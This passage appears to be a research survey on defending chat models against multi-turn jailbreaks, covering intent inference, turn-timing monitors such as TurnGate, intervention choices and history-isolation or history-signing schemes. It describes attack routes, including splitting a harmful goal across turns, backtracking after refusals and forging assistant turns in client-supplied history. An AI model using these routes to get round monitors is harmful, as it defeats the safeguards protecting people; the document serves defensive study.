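All these methods assume that a reader can infer a user's purpose from the text. The first difficulty is that people leave out much of the relevant context. *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (2026) gives the example of a request about brushing teeth with laundry detergent. To recognise the harm, a model has to supply knowledge and social norms that are not in the request.

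Users can also misstate their purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on sets of requests that keep the task nearly constant but change the purpose. A good model should give full help only when the purpose is benign, and current models struggle to do this. A model that adjusted its help better would serve honest users, but it would also help anyone who learned to claim a benign purpose, because it cannot tell from the claim alone whether it is true.

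A model can give less weight to the stated purpose and more to what the answer would make possible. TRACE's instructions do this when a user claims to be doing research or journalism. The claim counts as a cue only if it is what makes the request seem acceptable and the information would be just as useful to someone with harmful intent. The rule is sensible, but it has the model judge how much harm the answer could do instead of what the user wants.

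Checking inferred purposes does not remove the difficulty. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a check in which a model compares a generated statement of intent with a reference annotation and rejects the statement if it presents a harmful request as benign or a benign request as harmful. For TRACE, two people independently labelled 200 examples. Their choices of action agreed with each other with a weighted kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their kappas with Claude were 0.82 and 0.81.

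These figures show that careful readers interpret the conversations in similar ways, but not that the readers would be right about real users.

Even a model that correctly infers a harmful purpose may not refuse. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* reports that most of 15 recent models reliably refused harmful aims stated outright but often fulfilled those they had to infer. More reasoning reduced this gap but didn't close it. TRACE addresses the problem by training the model to answer in line with its assessment of the purpose. Bidirectional inference goes further, because a decision to refuse blocks the answer regardless of what the main model would have done.

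### When the judge reads the same persuasive history

A conversation history that makes the last request look acceptable to the main model may also mislead a judge that reads it. The risk is greatest in TRACE, where one model writes both the assessment and the answer, but a separate language model may have been trained on similar data and have similar weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe gives some reason for concern, since it classified a smaller share of the same final answer as harmful when the model had also received earlier turns.

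One reply is that judging is a different task from answering, because the main model's task is to be helpful and continue the conversation, while the judge is instructed to look for manipulation. Ma and colleagues rely on earlier findings that models recognise harmful content better when they evaluate it than when they generate it. Mariaccia and colleagues' finding that models answer requests they classify as harmful also supports this reply. But Mariaccia and colleagues tested only single requests, so their result does not show that the advantage persists in a long and persuasive conversation.

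Instructing the main model to infer the user's purpose seems to help only partly on its own. *TRACE* reports a test in which Llama-3.1-8B was told to review the whole conversation before each answer and consider what the user was ultimately trying to achieve. This reduced the average attack success rate from 74.9% to 44.0%, but average compliance with harmless requests also fell, from 93.0% to 61.1%.

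In the same tests, a separate judge, Llama Guard 3, stopped fewer attacks. The developers also gave it the full conversation and asked it to consider where the user's requests were heading. It checked each answer and replaced those it considered unsafe. The average ASR was still 55.1%, though compliance remained at 90.3%. This shows that using a separate judge is not sufficient, but the result may be due more to the guard model than to the history. Llama Guard 3 was built to score individual messages, and the developers did not test it without the history.

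Bidirectional inference avoids this problem by withholding the history from the judge. The low attack success rates that Tong and colleagues report suggest that this often works when the last message or answer is revealing. But the judge then lacks the evidence it needs to recognise an aim that the user has divided among several turns. THRD takes a middle course by judging the history and also scoring the request. A request that scores 4 or 5 leads to a refusal even if the history looks safe, which limits the effect of a mistaken history judgement.

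Having to write out both a benign and an adversarial explanation of a conversation could help a judge resist a persuasive story. No published test isolates this effect. In *TRACE*, when the adversarial score was 5 or 6, the action shifted from DECLINE towards ALLOW as the benign score rose from 2 to 8. The actions are therefore consistent with the scores, but the model learned both from the same examples. To find out whether the two explanations help, researchers would have to train a version without them on the same data and with the same rewards.

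Ma and colleagues also tried instructing the judge to give both readings and prefer the lower risk score unless the structure of the request supports the harmful reading. They used this instruction to reduce false alarms, not to test whether a persuasive history could mislead the judge.

An adaptive attacker might also tailor messages to the judge. Several attacks in these tests changed their messages after seeing the defended model's answers, but none was designed around the judge's instructions. *TRACE* notes that an attacker who knew the format of the written assessment could try to manipulate it or avoid the listed cues. Ma and colleagues warn that attacks optimised against THRD's prompts or scoring could make it less effective.

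## Choosing the turn at which to intervene

A monitor can detect a harmful conversation and still act at the wrong turn. It may block so early that it refuses questions students, journalists and security staff also ask, or so late that the user already has all the information they needed. Most of the tests described so far do not measure this timing, because they give one verdict per conversation or record only whether the attack succeeded.

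Researchers also disagree about what good timing is. Hu, Salih and colleagues prefer the earliest possible alarm in a jailbreak, as long as the detector stays accurate. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) penalise early blocks and train a monitor to find the exact turn at which an answer would complete what the user needs.

### The closure point

Suppose a forbidden result requires three pieces of information, A, B and C, each harmless alone. A user gets A at turn 1 and B at turn 2, then asks about C at turn 3. Blocking at turn 1 or 2 would withhold A or B from everyone who wants them for other reasons. Blocking at turn 4 would be too late if the user already had C.

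The closure point is the earliest turn at which giving the answer would complete what a user needs to cause harm. Shen and colleagues define it as

t* = min { t : Suff(H_(t-1), p_t, r̃_t, g) = 1 }

Here r̃_t is the candidate answer, which the model has written but the user has not yet received, and g is the harmful goal. Suff equals 1 if the history, the new message and the candidate answer together contain enough information for a capable person to achieve g. If Suff never equals 1, t* is infinite.

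The definition includes the candidate answer because the request does not determine what the model will reveal. At turn 3, the model might give a general explanation that omits C, in which case the conversation has not reached closure. A monitor that reads only the request cannot distinguish this answer from one that contains C. The model may also reveal more than the user asked for. If it mentions C while answering the question about B, the closure point is turn 2, and nothing in the user's message shows it.

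Like SpecGuard, such a monitor has to hold back each answer until its check finishes, so the user cannot read the answer as the model writes it.

### How TurnGate learns when to block

Shen and colleagues' monitor, TurnGate, receives the full history, the new message and the candidate answer at every turn, then outputs PASS or BLOCK. PASS delivers the answer, while BLOCK replaces it with a refusal and, in the basic version, ends the conversation.

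The reward for each decision depends on its position relative to the closure point:

| Decision | Situation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| PASS | Before the closure point, or anywhere in a harmless conversation | Positive |
| PASS | At the closure point | Negative |
| BLOCK | At the closure point | Positive |
| BLOCK | Before the closure point | Negative, but less so near the closure point |
| BLOCK | Anywhere in a harmless conversation | Negative |

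The penalty for an early block is c(1 − φ), where c is the full penalty. In the linear version, φ = t/t*, where t is the turn at which the block occurs and t* is the closure point. If the closure point is turn 4, a block at turn 3 incurs a quarter of the full penalty, and a block at turn 1 incurs three quarters.

Training starts from Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the researchers split each conversation into one example per turn, with PASS or BLOCK as the correct output. Examples with larger rewards or penalties count for more. The second stage applies reinforcement learning to stored conversations. It values each decision by

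A_t = R_t + γλA_(t+1)

R_t is the normalised reward at turn t, and γ and λ set how much later rewards count. Training makes decisions with a high A_t more likely. It also limits the size of each change and penalises the model for moving far from its first-stage version.

### Conversations with a known closure point

These rewards require conversations whose closure point is known. Shen and colleagues therefore built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID) from 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests about chemistry and cybersecurity. They generated 20 conversations from each request, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations.

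An automated attacker produced the harmful conversations by trying several possible next questions, following the more promising ones, and returning to an earlier turn when the model refused or gave nothing useful. After each answer, a judge model decided whether the conversation contained enough information to achieve the harmful goal. If so, the conversation ended and that turn became the closure point. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked that the information was sufficient at that turn and insufficient one turn earlier.

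For the harmless conversations, the same program pursued a legitimate request with similar vocabulary until it got a full answer. In one example, a sociological discussion of drug trafficking, three of the monitors that Shen and colleagues compared with TurnGate wrongly blocked the conversation, each at a different turn. Like Qwen3Guard's paired training examples, these conversations discourage a monitor from relying on alarming words.

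The harmless labels, however, come from the original requests. The researchers set t* to infinity for all these conversations and ran their second check only on the harmful ones. A conversation that began with a legitimate request could still have collected enough information for some harmful goal.

### How well TurnGate finds the right turn

The test conversations came from requests that did not appear in the training data. In the table, a miss is a harmful conversation that the monitor never blocked, and false-positive rates are per conversation.

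| Monitor | False-positive rate | Exact block | Early block | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 13.7% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the history and candidate answer | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
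| TurnGate after the first training stage | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

Recognising an attack is different from choosing when to block it, as the results for the model trained on whole-conversation labels show. It missed the fewest attacks, mostly because it blocked early, but it also stopped 39.1% of the harmless conversations. TurnGate missed about twice as many attacks but stopped fewer than half as many harmless conversations. TurnGate's false-positive rate is still high, but these harmless conversations were meant to look suspicious, so ordinary ones should cause fewer false alarms.

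Shen and colleagues attribute the gain from reinforcement learning to more accurate timing, which the table only partly supports. The miss rate fell by 20.2 percentage points, while exact blocks rose by 7.1 points and early blocks by 13.1. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from blocking before the closure point.

The results also do not show how much the candidate answer helps. GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks when it read the answer than when it read only the user's messages, but its instructions also differed. One was to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content, and the other was to judge whether the requests were leading towards a harmful goal. A fair test would compare TurnGate trained with and without the candidate answer, but Shen and colleagues did not run one. In their printed example of a successful block, the user openly states a criminal purpose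 in the last request, so a monitor could have stopped it without reading the answer.

An adaptive attacker could still defeat TurnGate fairly often. The attacker saw each delivered answer or refusal and could return to an earlier turn to try another route. The attack success rate was 26% with five attempts per goal and just under 68% with 25. Against a monitor that asks a model to infer the user's intention, the rate with 25 attempts was about 77%.

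### Transfer to other domains, attackers and models

TurnGate lost much of its accuracy when Shen and colleagues trained it on one subject and tested it on the other:

| Training subject | Test subject | False-positive rate | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 7.1% | 20.8% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 13.7% | 50.3% |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 26.1% | 41.2% |

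The TurnGate paper calls the loss moderate, and TurnGate still got a better combined score than the other monitors in this test. But its miss rate more than doubled in one direction and more than tripled in the other. The versions trained and tested on a single subject also had false-positive rates much lower than the 16.6% of the version trained on both. TurnGate seems to rely partly on knowledge of the subject and partly on a general pattern of information building up.

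On other collections of harmful requests, TurnGate lowered the attack success rate in 10 of 12 categories. The two exceptions were economic harm and malware or hacking. Shen and colleagues suggest that these categories differ too much from the technical attacks in the training data. That explanation is plausible for economic harm but surprising for hacking, since half the training requests concerned cybersecurity.

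TurnGate was trained on conversations with answers from GPT-5.2, but it also reduced successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro without retraining. It helped against a different automated attacker too, though less than in the original setting.

### Shorter reward windows

TurnGate's training uses rewards from later turns to judge earlier decisions. In October 2026, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested whether this is necessary. They retrained TurnGate from the same first-stage model and changed only the number of later turns, K, whose rewards count:

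A_t^(K) = R_t + R_(t+1) + … + R_(t+K)

The sum stops at the end of the conversation if that comes sooner. With K = 0, the model learns from the current turn's reward alone. The full version adds every later reward at full weight.

Wei and colleagues used the same combined score as Shen and colleagues. It is the harmonic mean of the share of harmless conversations that the monitor lets through and a timing score for harmful ones. The timing score is 1 for an exact block, t/t* for an early block, and 0 for a miss. Both papers call the combined score F1, but unlike the usual F1, it takes timing into account.

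With the original threshold of 0.5, longer windows generally gave better results. Wei and colleagues then chose a separate threshold for each version on validation data, and the advantage almost disappeared:

| Version | Threshold | Combined score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward only (K = 0) | 0.343 | 0.661 | 0.810 |
| All remaining rewards | 0.463 | 0.664 | 0.809 |

The AUROC here measures how well the model ranks closure points above other turns, regardless of threshold. Longer windows mostly changed the scale of the scores, so a fixed threshold made shorter windows look worse than they were.

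This result concerns the training signal. It does not show whether TurnGate needs the conversation history to make a decision, because every version read the whole conversation at each turn. Testing that would require removing earlier turns from the model's input. The reward at the current turn also depends on the history, because the judge used the accumulated conversation to locate the closure point. Once the data identify the right decision at each turn, the model may have little more to learn from later rewards.

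The experiment used one random seed and one dataset. At the original threshold, the retrained full version did worse than the published TurnGate, with a combined score of 0.644 compared with 0.699 and a miss rate of 30.6% compared with 17.7%. Wei and colleagues trained for three epochs (passes through the data), while Shen and colleagues report five, which may explain some of the gap. The comparison between reward windows is still fair because all the retrained versions had the same training.

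### Enough for whom?

In the example with A, B and C, a user who already knows A and B reaches the closure point with the first answer that contains C. Another user may have all three and still lack the skill to combine them. Whether a text is sufficient can therefore depend on the user. The formal definition avoids this by assuming a "capable actor", but a monitor has little information about the actual user's abilities. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the exact turn depends on prior knowledge and on the choice of judge, and describe their labels as empirical estimates.

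The definition also depends on the goal g, which TurnGate never receives. If an honest user and an attacker have exactly the same conversation, TurnGate will be wrong about one of them, just as a single-message filter is when both send the same message. An operator can decide that some answers are too dangerous to give anyone, but that is a judgement about content that finding the right turn cannot replace.

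Sufficiency does not measure how much the model contributed, either. A conversation may contain everything a user needs even though all of it is easy to find elsewhere. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) addresses this by including a harmful scenario in its test only if the scenario needs meaningful help from a model beyond what a web search or standard reference would provide.

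Careful annotators could therefore disagree about the turn even if they agree that the conversation is harmful. One might choose the turn that supplies the last fact, and another the later turn that explains how to combine the facts. Shen and colleagues resolved disagreements between their judge models but report neither the number of disagreements nor any measure of agreement with human experts. Flagging the turn just before or after the labelled one may sometimes be reasonable.

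### Warnings before closure

If the exact turn is uncertain, one option is to look for signs of danger earlier. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures success by how many turns an alarm comes before the compliance point. The compliance point is the first turn at which at least two of three classifiers label the model's answer harmful. It can differ from the closure point, because a set of answers may together be sufficient for harm even if each one would pass the classifiers.

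SafeDream decides before the model answers. It adds up evidence as follows:

G_t = max(0, G_(t-1) + Λ_t − κ)

Λ_t is the risk score of turn t expressed as log odds, and κ is its average in harmless conversations. Unlike the simple running score described earlier, this total falls when a turn looks less risky than average. If the total is high but still below the threshold, the system simulates three more turns, once with messages typical of attacks and once with harmless ones. A large difference between the two outcomes triggers an early alarm, but it shows only that an attacker could exploit the conversation from that point, which harmless users can also reach.

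On average, SafeDream raised the alarm 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the compliance point, with false-positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAST, a system that is meant to warn earlier. It estimates the probability that the first unsafe turn will come one turn later, two turns later, and so on. RECAST predicted 88.3% of the failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 12.3%.

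An alarm that comes two turns early is useful if the system responds by examining the next answers more closely. If the system refuses immediately, it withholds answers that are not yet enough for harm, which Shen and colleagues penalise.

### What to do when the alarm is raised

Suppose p is the probability that the next answer would complete a harmful set. Let h be the harm this would cause, c the cost of the system's action to a harmless user, and e the share of the harm that the action prevents. Acting is better than doing nothing if

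p × e × h > (1 − p) × c

Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong refusal has a penalty of 1, a harmful completion has a penalty of 20, and refusal always prevents the harm. Refusing is then better than doing nothing when p is above about 5%. Suppose also that a clarifying question has a penalty of only 0.1 when the user is harmless, and prevents half of the harm. Asking is then the best choice when p is between about 1% and 8%, and refusing is best above that. If the question prevented only a tenth of the harm, asking would never be the best choice, because a milder action has to keep a larger share of refusal's benefit than of its penalty.

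Guo and colleagues trained a monitor, TrajSafe, to choose among such actions. It reads the history and the new request, but not the candidate answer. It can let the main model answer normally, or instruct it to ask about the user's purpose, shape the answer, redirect the user to a safer goal, or refuse. TRACE's choice between a full answer, general help and refusal is a simpler version of the same idea. TrajSafe's training reward is

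R = 0.5(1 − d) + 0.5s

Here d is the harmfulness of the conversation, from 0 to 1, and s is the score for the monitor's restraint. In a harmless conversation, s is 1 if the monitor never intervenes and below 0.3 if it does. In a harmful conversation, s is 0 for no interventions and 1 for one or two, then falls by 0.3 for each intervention after the second.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the main model, TrajSafe cut the share of harmful conversations in which the model gave harmful help from 86.4% to 9.9%, while over-refusal in harmless conversations rose only from 8.9% to 11.6%. Gpt-oss-safeguard, which read the user's messages with the full history and warned the main model when it found a problem, cut harmful help only to 29.6% and raised over-refusal to 55.5%. In harmful conversations, TrajSafe used redirection and questions more often than outright refusal.

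These results make milder actions look promising, but Guo and colleagues' ablation compared training methods, not sets of actions, so a version of TrajSafe that could only pass or refuse might have done nearly as well. Language models also simulated all the users, and real people may respond differently to a question about their purpose.

Each action has its own weaknesses:

- **Refusal** reliably withholds the answer, but it also tells an adaptive attacker which request failed. TurnGate's attacker used this information to choose another route.
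- **A limited answer** lets a harmless user continue. In the abstract example, the model could explain the subject in general terms and leave out C. The monitor must still keep track of what the limited answers reveal together. They can also be less useful: on a general knowledge exam, TrajSafe lost marks mainly in professional law and medicine, in one kind of case because it treated an exam question as a real consultation.
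- **A clarifying question** helps if an honest reply changes what the model is willing to provide. *Useless but Safe?* tests this by comparing conversations in which the user explains a harmless purpose with others in which the user only objects or keeps talking. An attacker can give the same explanation, and it then becomes part of the history.
- **Human review** can use context and expertise that a small monitor lacks, but a reviewer can rarely decide within the few seconds a chat user expects to wait. If a monitor flagged 1% of a million harmless conversations a day, reviewers would have 10,000 false alarms to read. Review is more practical for rare, serious cases and for appeals against a block.
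- **Ending the session** prevents further attempts in that conversation, but a wrong decision costs a harmless user the most. The user cannot explain the request or continue with an unrelated task, while an attacker may be able to start again in a new session.

*D-Judge* describes another option, rewriting the answer without changing its meaning. This is meant to disrupt automated attacks that use a judge model's score to plan the next message. In tests with five multi-turn attacks, it reduced the average attack success rate to 8.6%. It would probably help less against a person who reads the answers directly, because the content stays the same.

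## Limiting which earlier turns reach the model

Most of the actions a monitor can take leave the conversation in place. After a refusal or a limited answer, the turns that led up to it are still in the history, and the main model reads them again at the next turn. History isolation removes or replaces some of those turns. If F is the rule that turns the full history into what the main model receives, then

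r_t = M(F(H_(t-1)), p_t)

Without isolation, F returns the history unchanged. If F returns nothing, the model answers every message as if it were the first. A safety judge can have a rule of its own, G:

v_t = C(G(H_(t-1)), p_t)

Here v_t is the verdict. A judge that checks answers also receives the candidate answer. F limits what can influence the answer, while G limits both the judge's evidence and the text that could mislead it. An operator can choose F and G separately. For example, bidirectional inference gives the full history to the main model but not to the judge, while the adapted Llama Guard 3 in *TRACE* receives the full conversation.

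| Rule | What the main model receives | Status against gradual jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Pretext stripping | The full history; only the judge loses it | Proposed; a close relative has been part of a tested system |
| Last k turns | The k most recent turns | Indirect evidence from experiments that shorten the history |
| Session cap | The full history up to a limit, then nothing | In use, apparently untested |
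| Fresh start after a flag | Nothing from before the flag | In use, apparently untested |
| Deletion of flagged turns | Everything except those turns | In use, apparently untested |
| Summary | A short account of the earlier turns | Related methods tested for judges, apparently not for the main model |
| Self-contained request | The latest message, rewritten to include what it refers to | Apparently untested, although simpler rewording has been tested |

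An invented, harmless conversation shows what context each rule removes. A user mentions a wasps' nest in the loft at turn 1 and adds at turn 2 that a child in the house is allergic to stings. Turns 3 to 5 are about ladders and protective clothing. At turn 6 the user asks, "What kills them all fastest?"

### Pretext stripping

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, gave pretext stripping its name. They propose the following procedure:

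1. The safety system takes the latest message without any earlier turns.
2. It checks whether this message violates the policy.
3. If it does, the system refuses, even if the message seems innocent in context. Otherwise, the main model can answer with the full history.

If C returns 1 for a violation and the system also keeps its ordinary check, it refuses when

C(∅, p_t) = 1 or C(H_(t-1), p_t) = 1

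where ∅ is an empty history. The extra check can only add refusals. It cannot let through an attack that the ordinary check would have stopped, but it can block harmless requests, such as the question about the wasps. Kumarappan and Mujoo describe it as a check on the final, harmful message. A deployed system does not know which message will be the final one, so it has to run the check at every turn, and each turn is another chance of a false alarm.

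Kumarappan and Mujoo inferred the defence from a comparison and did not test it in this paper. They sent 1,500 scripted five-message attacks to seven models, then sent only the last message of each attack. On GPT-4o Mini, for example, the attack success rate for requests about illegal activities was 33.5% with the earlier messages and 0.7% without them. The abstract of their defence paper, *Evaluating and Mitigating Contextual Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), proposes pretext stripping based on the same kind of comparison and gives no results for a working version.

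The comparison removed the history from the model that wrote the answer, whereas pretext stripping removes it from the judge, so the defence itself still needs testing. The results would apply to pretext stripping only if the judge flagged the same requests that the model refused. All the conversations were attacks, so the comparison also gives no false-positive rate.

Removing the earlier turns did not remove the whole pretext either, because the last message in the attacks about illegal activities restated the user's supposed reason for asking. Kumarappan and Mujoo also suggest a version that removes the justification from the request itself. This is harder to build than a filter that drops earlier turns, because separating a request from its justification requires a judgement about which words matter. For example, "for a house with an allergic child" is a justification, but it also changes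 what a good answer would be.

They interpret the near-immunity of Gemini 2.5 Flash as a sign that Google's safeguards assess each request independently of the earlier conversation. In several cases, Google's service blocked the request before the model generated any output. This shows that a filter acted, but not whether it received the earlier turns, because a filter that processed the whole conversation and detected the attack would have produced the same result.

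The closest tested method is the forward step of bidirectional inference, but Tong and colleagues give no attack success rates for that step alone. Kumarappan and Mujoo do not recommend relying on pretext stripping alone. Their list of possible defences also includes reviewing the entire conversation before the model answers a potentially harmful request.

### The last k turns

A window keeps the k most recent turns:

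F_k(H_(t-1)) = (p_(t-k), r_(t-k)), …, (p_(t-1), r_(t-1))

The application drops the oldest turn each time it adds a new one. It has to keep the operator's standing instructions separately, or they would eventually drop out too. With k = 2, the main model at turn 6 of the wasp conversation receives only turns 4 and 5, on ladders and clothing. It may still work out what "them" refers to, but it probably no longer has the information about the child's allergy, which affects which treatments are safe indoors.

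The window limits what the model reads, but earlier turns can still influence its answer indirectly. When the model answers turn 3, the window contains turns 1 and 2. That answer may repeat or build on something from turn 1, and the model reads it at turns 4 and 5, when its new answers may include the same material. An idea can therefore pass from answer to answer long after the turn that introduced it has left the window, even with k = 1.

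Keeping the user's messages and dropping the model's answers would interrupt this process. But follow-up questions often refer to those answers, and without them the model may not be able to tell what the user means.

Choosing k is also difficult. Wei and colleagues found that, on average, about half of the messages in successful automated attacks were enough to make the same progress in a new conversation. A window that keeps half of an attack may therefore do little to stop it. The evidence is indirect, because the model wrote new answers in the shortened conversations, while a window would preserve the original ones. Still, many of these attacks had only two to five turns, and a window short enough to disrupt them would also disrupt many ordinary conversations.

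### Session caps and the case of Bing Chat

A session cap leaves the history intact until turn T, then ends the conversation. The next message starts a new session with an empty history. Unlike with a window, the user can easily tell that the history is gone and knows to tell the chatbot about the wasps and the allergy again.

Microsoft capped the length of chat sessions soon after it launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. In a post about the first week, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*, the company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into answers that were unhelpful or did not fit its intended tone. Microsoft explained that a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied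 the tone of the user's messages.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* then announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, again on the grounds that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. According to the company's data, the vast majority of users found what they wanted within 5 turns, and about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. At the end of each session, users had to clear the context before continuing.

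Microsoft soon raised the limit. In a follow-up post, *The new Bing and Edge*, it wrote that many users had asked for longer chats. It increased the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day and said it intended to go further. It also explained that its internal tests would not typically have found such long and intricate sessions. By 1 June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, the limits were 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day.

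Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023), which describes Bing's safety measures, calls the problem "conversational drift". It says the model received only "recent conversation history", so Bing used both a limited history and a cap.

Microsoft introduced the cap to keep the chatbot coherent and on tone, not specifically to stop jailbreaks. The two aims overlap, since some users were provoking the chatbot deliberately, but neither post about the limits reports a measured effect on its answers. Even the strictest limit, five turns, would have been long enough for gradual jailbreaks, including all of Kumarappan and Mujoo's scripted attacks.

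The daily limit may have mattered more for repeated attempts. Each of these three pairs of limits allowed a user ten full-length sessions per day, so the number of possible long attempts stayed the same while the session limit grew sixfold. The daily limit restricts an attacker only if the service can link the attempts to one person.

### Starting again or deleting the flagged turn

A system can also wait until a classifier intervenes before removing any turns. In Anthropic's API, for example, classifiers can interrupt an answer while the model is writing it. Anthropic's guide *Handle streaming refusals* says developers must then reset the context before continuing, either by clearing the whole history or by removing or rephrasing the turn that caused the refusal. Otherwise, the refusals will continue. The guide's sample program clears the whole history.

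If the user received part of an answer before the interruption, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat that text as incomplete and discard it. Otherwise the model could read part of the blocked answer at the next turn and continue from there.

A fresh start removes the persuasive history, so an attacker has to build it up again. It also lets a harmless user continue after a false alarm, unlike THRD, which refuses everything after one refusal. However, any useful work in the conversation also disappears from the context. If the judge reads only what the application sends, it no longer sees the evidence of the attempt either. An operator who wants to keep that evidence has to store it separately and pass it to the judge through G.

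Ending a conversation does not necessarily keep its earlier turns from reaching the model again. Some Claude models can close a chat after persistent harmful requests. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*, the user can then open a new chat or edit an earlier message and try again from there. Editing keeps all the turns before the edited message, so an attacker can return to a point where the model was still cooperating.

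Deleting only the flagged turn has a similar weakness. If the classifier flags turn 6 of a gradual jailbreak, deletion removes the request that went too far but keeps the five turns that made it look acceptable. The attacker can then reword the request. Deletion also removes the refusal, and so loses the restraining effect that Li, Zhang and colleagues measured.

Anthropic's guide presents deletion as a way to keep an application working after a refusal, and reports no tests of it as a defence. A stricter version would also delete the turns that prepared the request, but the system would have to identify those turns. SpecGuard's alarms could be a starting point because they can be traced to particular turns, but most detectors return only a score for the conversation.

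Replacing a bad answer with a safer one, instead of deleting it, had only a small effect in Weilnhammer and colleagues' mental-health conversations.

### Summaries

A summary keeps information from the whole conversation in much less space. In a rolling summary, a language model Q updates the text after every turn, and the main model receives it in place of the transcript:

s_t = Q(s_(t-1), p_t, r_t)

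r_(t+1) = M(s_t, p_(t+1))

Before turn 6 of the wasp conversation, the summary might read: "The user wants to get rid of a wasps' nest in the loft. A child in the house is allergic to stings." This is enough to answer the question safely. The summary loses the exact wording and the order of the turns, and later versions cannot recover anything Q has left out.

The model that writes the summary reads the same text that may have manipulated the main model. If a user says that she is a pest controller, the summary can easily present this as fact. At later turns, the main model then has no sign that it was only a claim, and the pretext may be more persuasive than it was in the transcript. The instructions for Q could require it to attribute claims to the user and to record every refusal. These instructions would need testing against attackers who write with the summary in mind.

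Researchers have tested shortened histories for judges. The memory in the detector by Albrethsen and colleagues is a kind of summary, made of numbers that no one can read. *Defensive M2S* describes guard models trained on conversations compressed into a single input, mainly to reduce the compute needed for training. The usual method requires a model to write an answer for every turn, then trains the guard model on every stage of the conversation. If all turns are the same length, the stages of a ten-turn conversation add up to 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 turns of text, while a compressed version contains at most ten.

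Such a guard model learns from the user's side of the conversation because the compressed input does not require the assistant's answers. This could be a weakness against attacks like Crescendo, where most of the harmful content is in those answers.

### Rewriting the message as a self-contained request

Another model, W, can use the history to rewrite the latest message, so that the main model does not need the history at all:

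p′_t = W(H_(t-1), p_t)

r_t = M(∅, p′_t)

For the wasp conversation, p′ might be "What is the fastest way to kill a wasps' nest in a loft, in a house where a child is allergic to stings?" The system can also give this text to a judge. This would address the main weakness of pretext stripping, which is that messages like "What kills them all fastest?" or "Go on" mean little by themselves. If the earlier turns point to a dangerous subject, the rewritten request should name it, which gives a single-message classifier something to recognise.

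The method depends entirely on how W rewrites the request. W can copy the attacker's justification into the new request, which keeps much of the pretext, or leave out so much that the user gets an answer to a different question. Rewriting also works poorly when the request is about earlier text, such as a request to shorten the third paragraph of a draft. W would have to copy the draft into the new request, and an attacker could exploit this by using a long document to bring earlier text back.

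The nearest test is in *D-Judge*, which includes paraphrasing and backtranslation among its baselines against Crescendo and four other multi-turn attacks. Paraphrasing rewords the user's message, while backtranslation reconstructs a request from the model's answer. Both can remove unusual wording that affects the model. However, *D-Judge* used both methods in their original settings, which do not turn a follow-up question into a self-contained one. The results are therefore little evidence of how well a rewriter would work if it read the conversation to find out what the user is referring to.

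### Histories that the client cannot forge

All of these rules depend on the history being genuine. If the application supplies the earlier turns, whoever controls the application can invent some of them. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* reports that adding an invented model answer to the history was enough to get restricted content from most leading systems.

Microsoft suggests two remedies. The first is to keep the history on the provider's server, so that the client sends only the new message. According to the company, Copilot and ChatGPT already work this way and are not vulnerable to this attack. The second is for the provider to sign the history. A simple version uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that only someone with a secret key K can compute:

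σ_t = MAC(K, H_t)

The provider returns σ_t with its answer, and the client sends it back with the history at the next turn. The provider then recomputes the code from that history. If even one word has changed, the two values will not match, and the provider can reject the request.

Neither remedy helps much when users run an open model themselves, because they control the whole input and can skip the check. Microsoft points out that supporting signatures would require changing the model's input format.

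Anthropic's API offers a partial example. Claude can reason in writing before it answers, and the API returns this reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks" that the application sends back at later turns. Anthropic signs each block to verify that Claude wrote it. According to an Anthropic help page, for some accounts and models the API now also returns an error if the operator's instructions, the available tools or the messages before the block have changed. The developer can avoid the error by dropping the affected blocks, so the check ties Claude's reasoning to its original context but does not stop a client from sending an edited conversation.

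A practical reason not to forbid all edits is that windows, deletion and summaries change the history, so a client that uses them would fail a strict signature check. Anthropic says that even routine changes to the operator's instructions, such as updating the time or the remaining token budget, invalidate earlier thinking blocks.

The provider could solve this by applying F on its own server after verifying the full history. Anthropic does something similar when its server replaces a long conversation with a summary, since its check then starts from the most recent summary. Alternatively, the provider could link the signatures so that the client can remove only the oldest items. Anthropic's thinking blocks work this way. A developer can remove them from the front of the history, but removing one from the middle invalidates all the later ones. Applying this rule to whole turns would let a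 client send only a window of recent turns but prevent it from deleting a single refusal.

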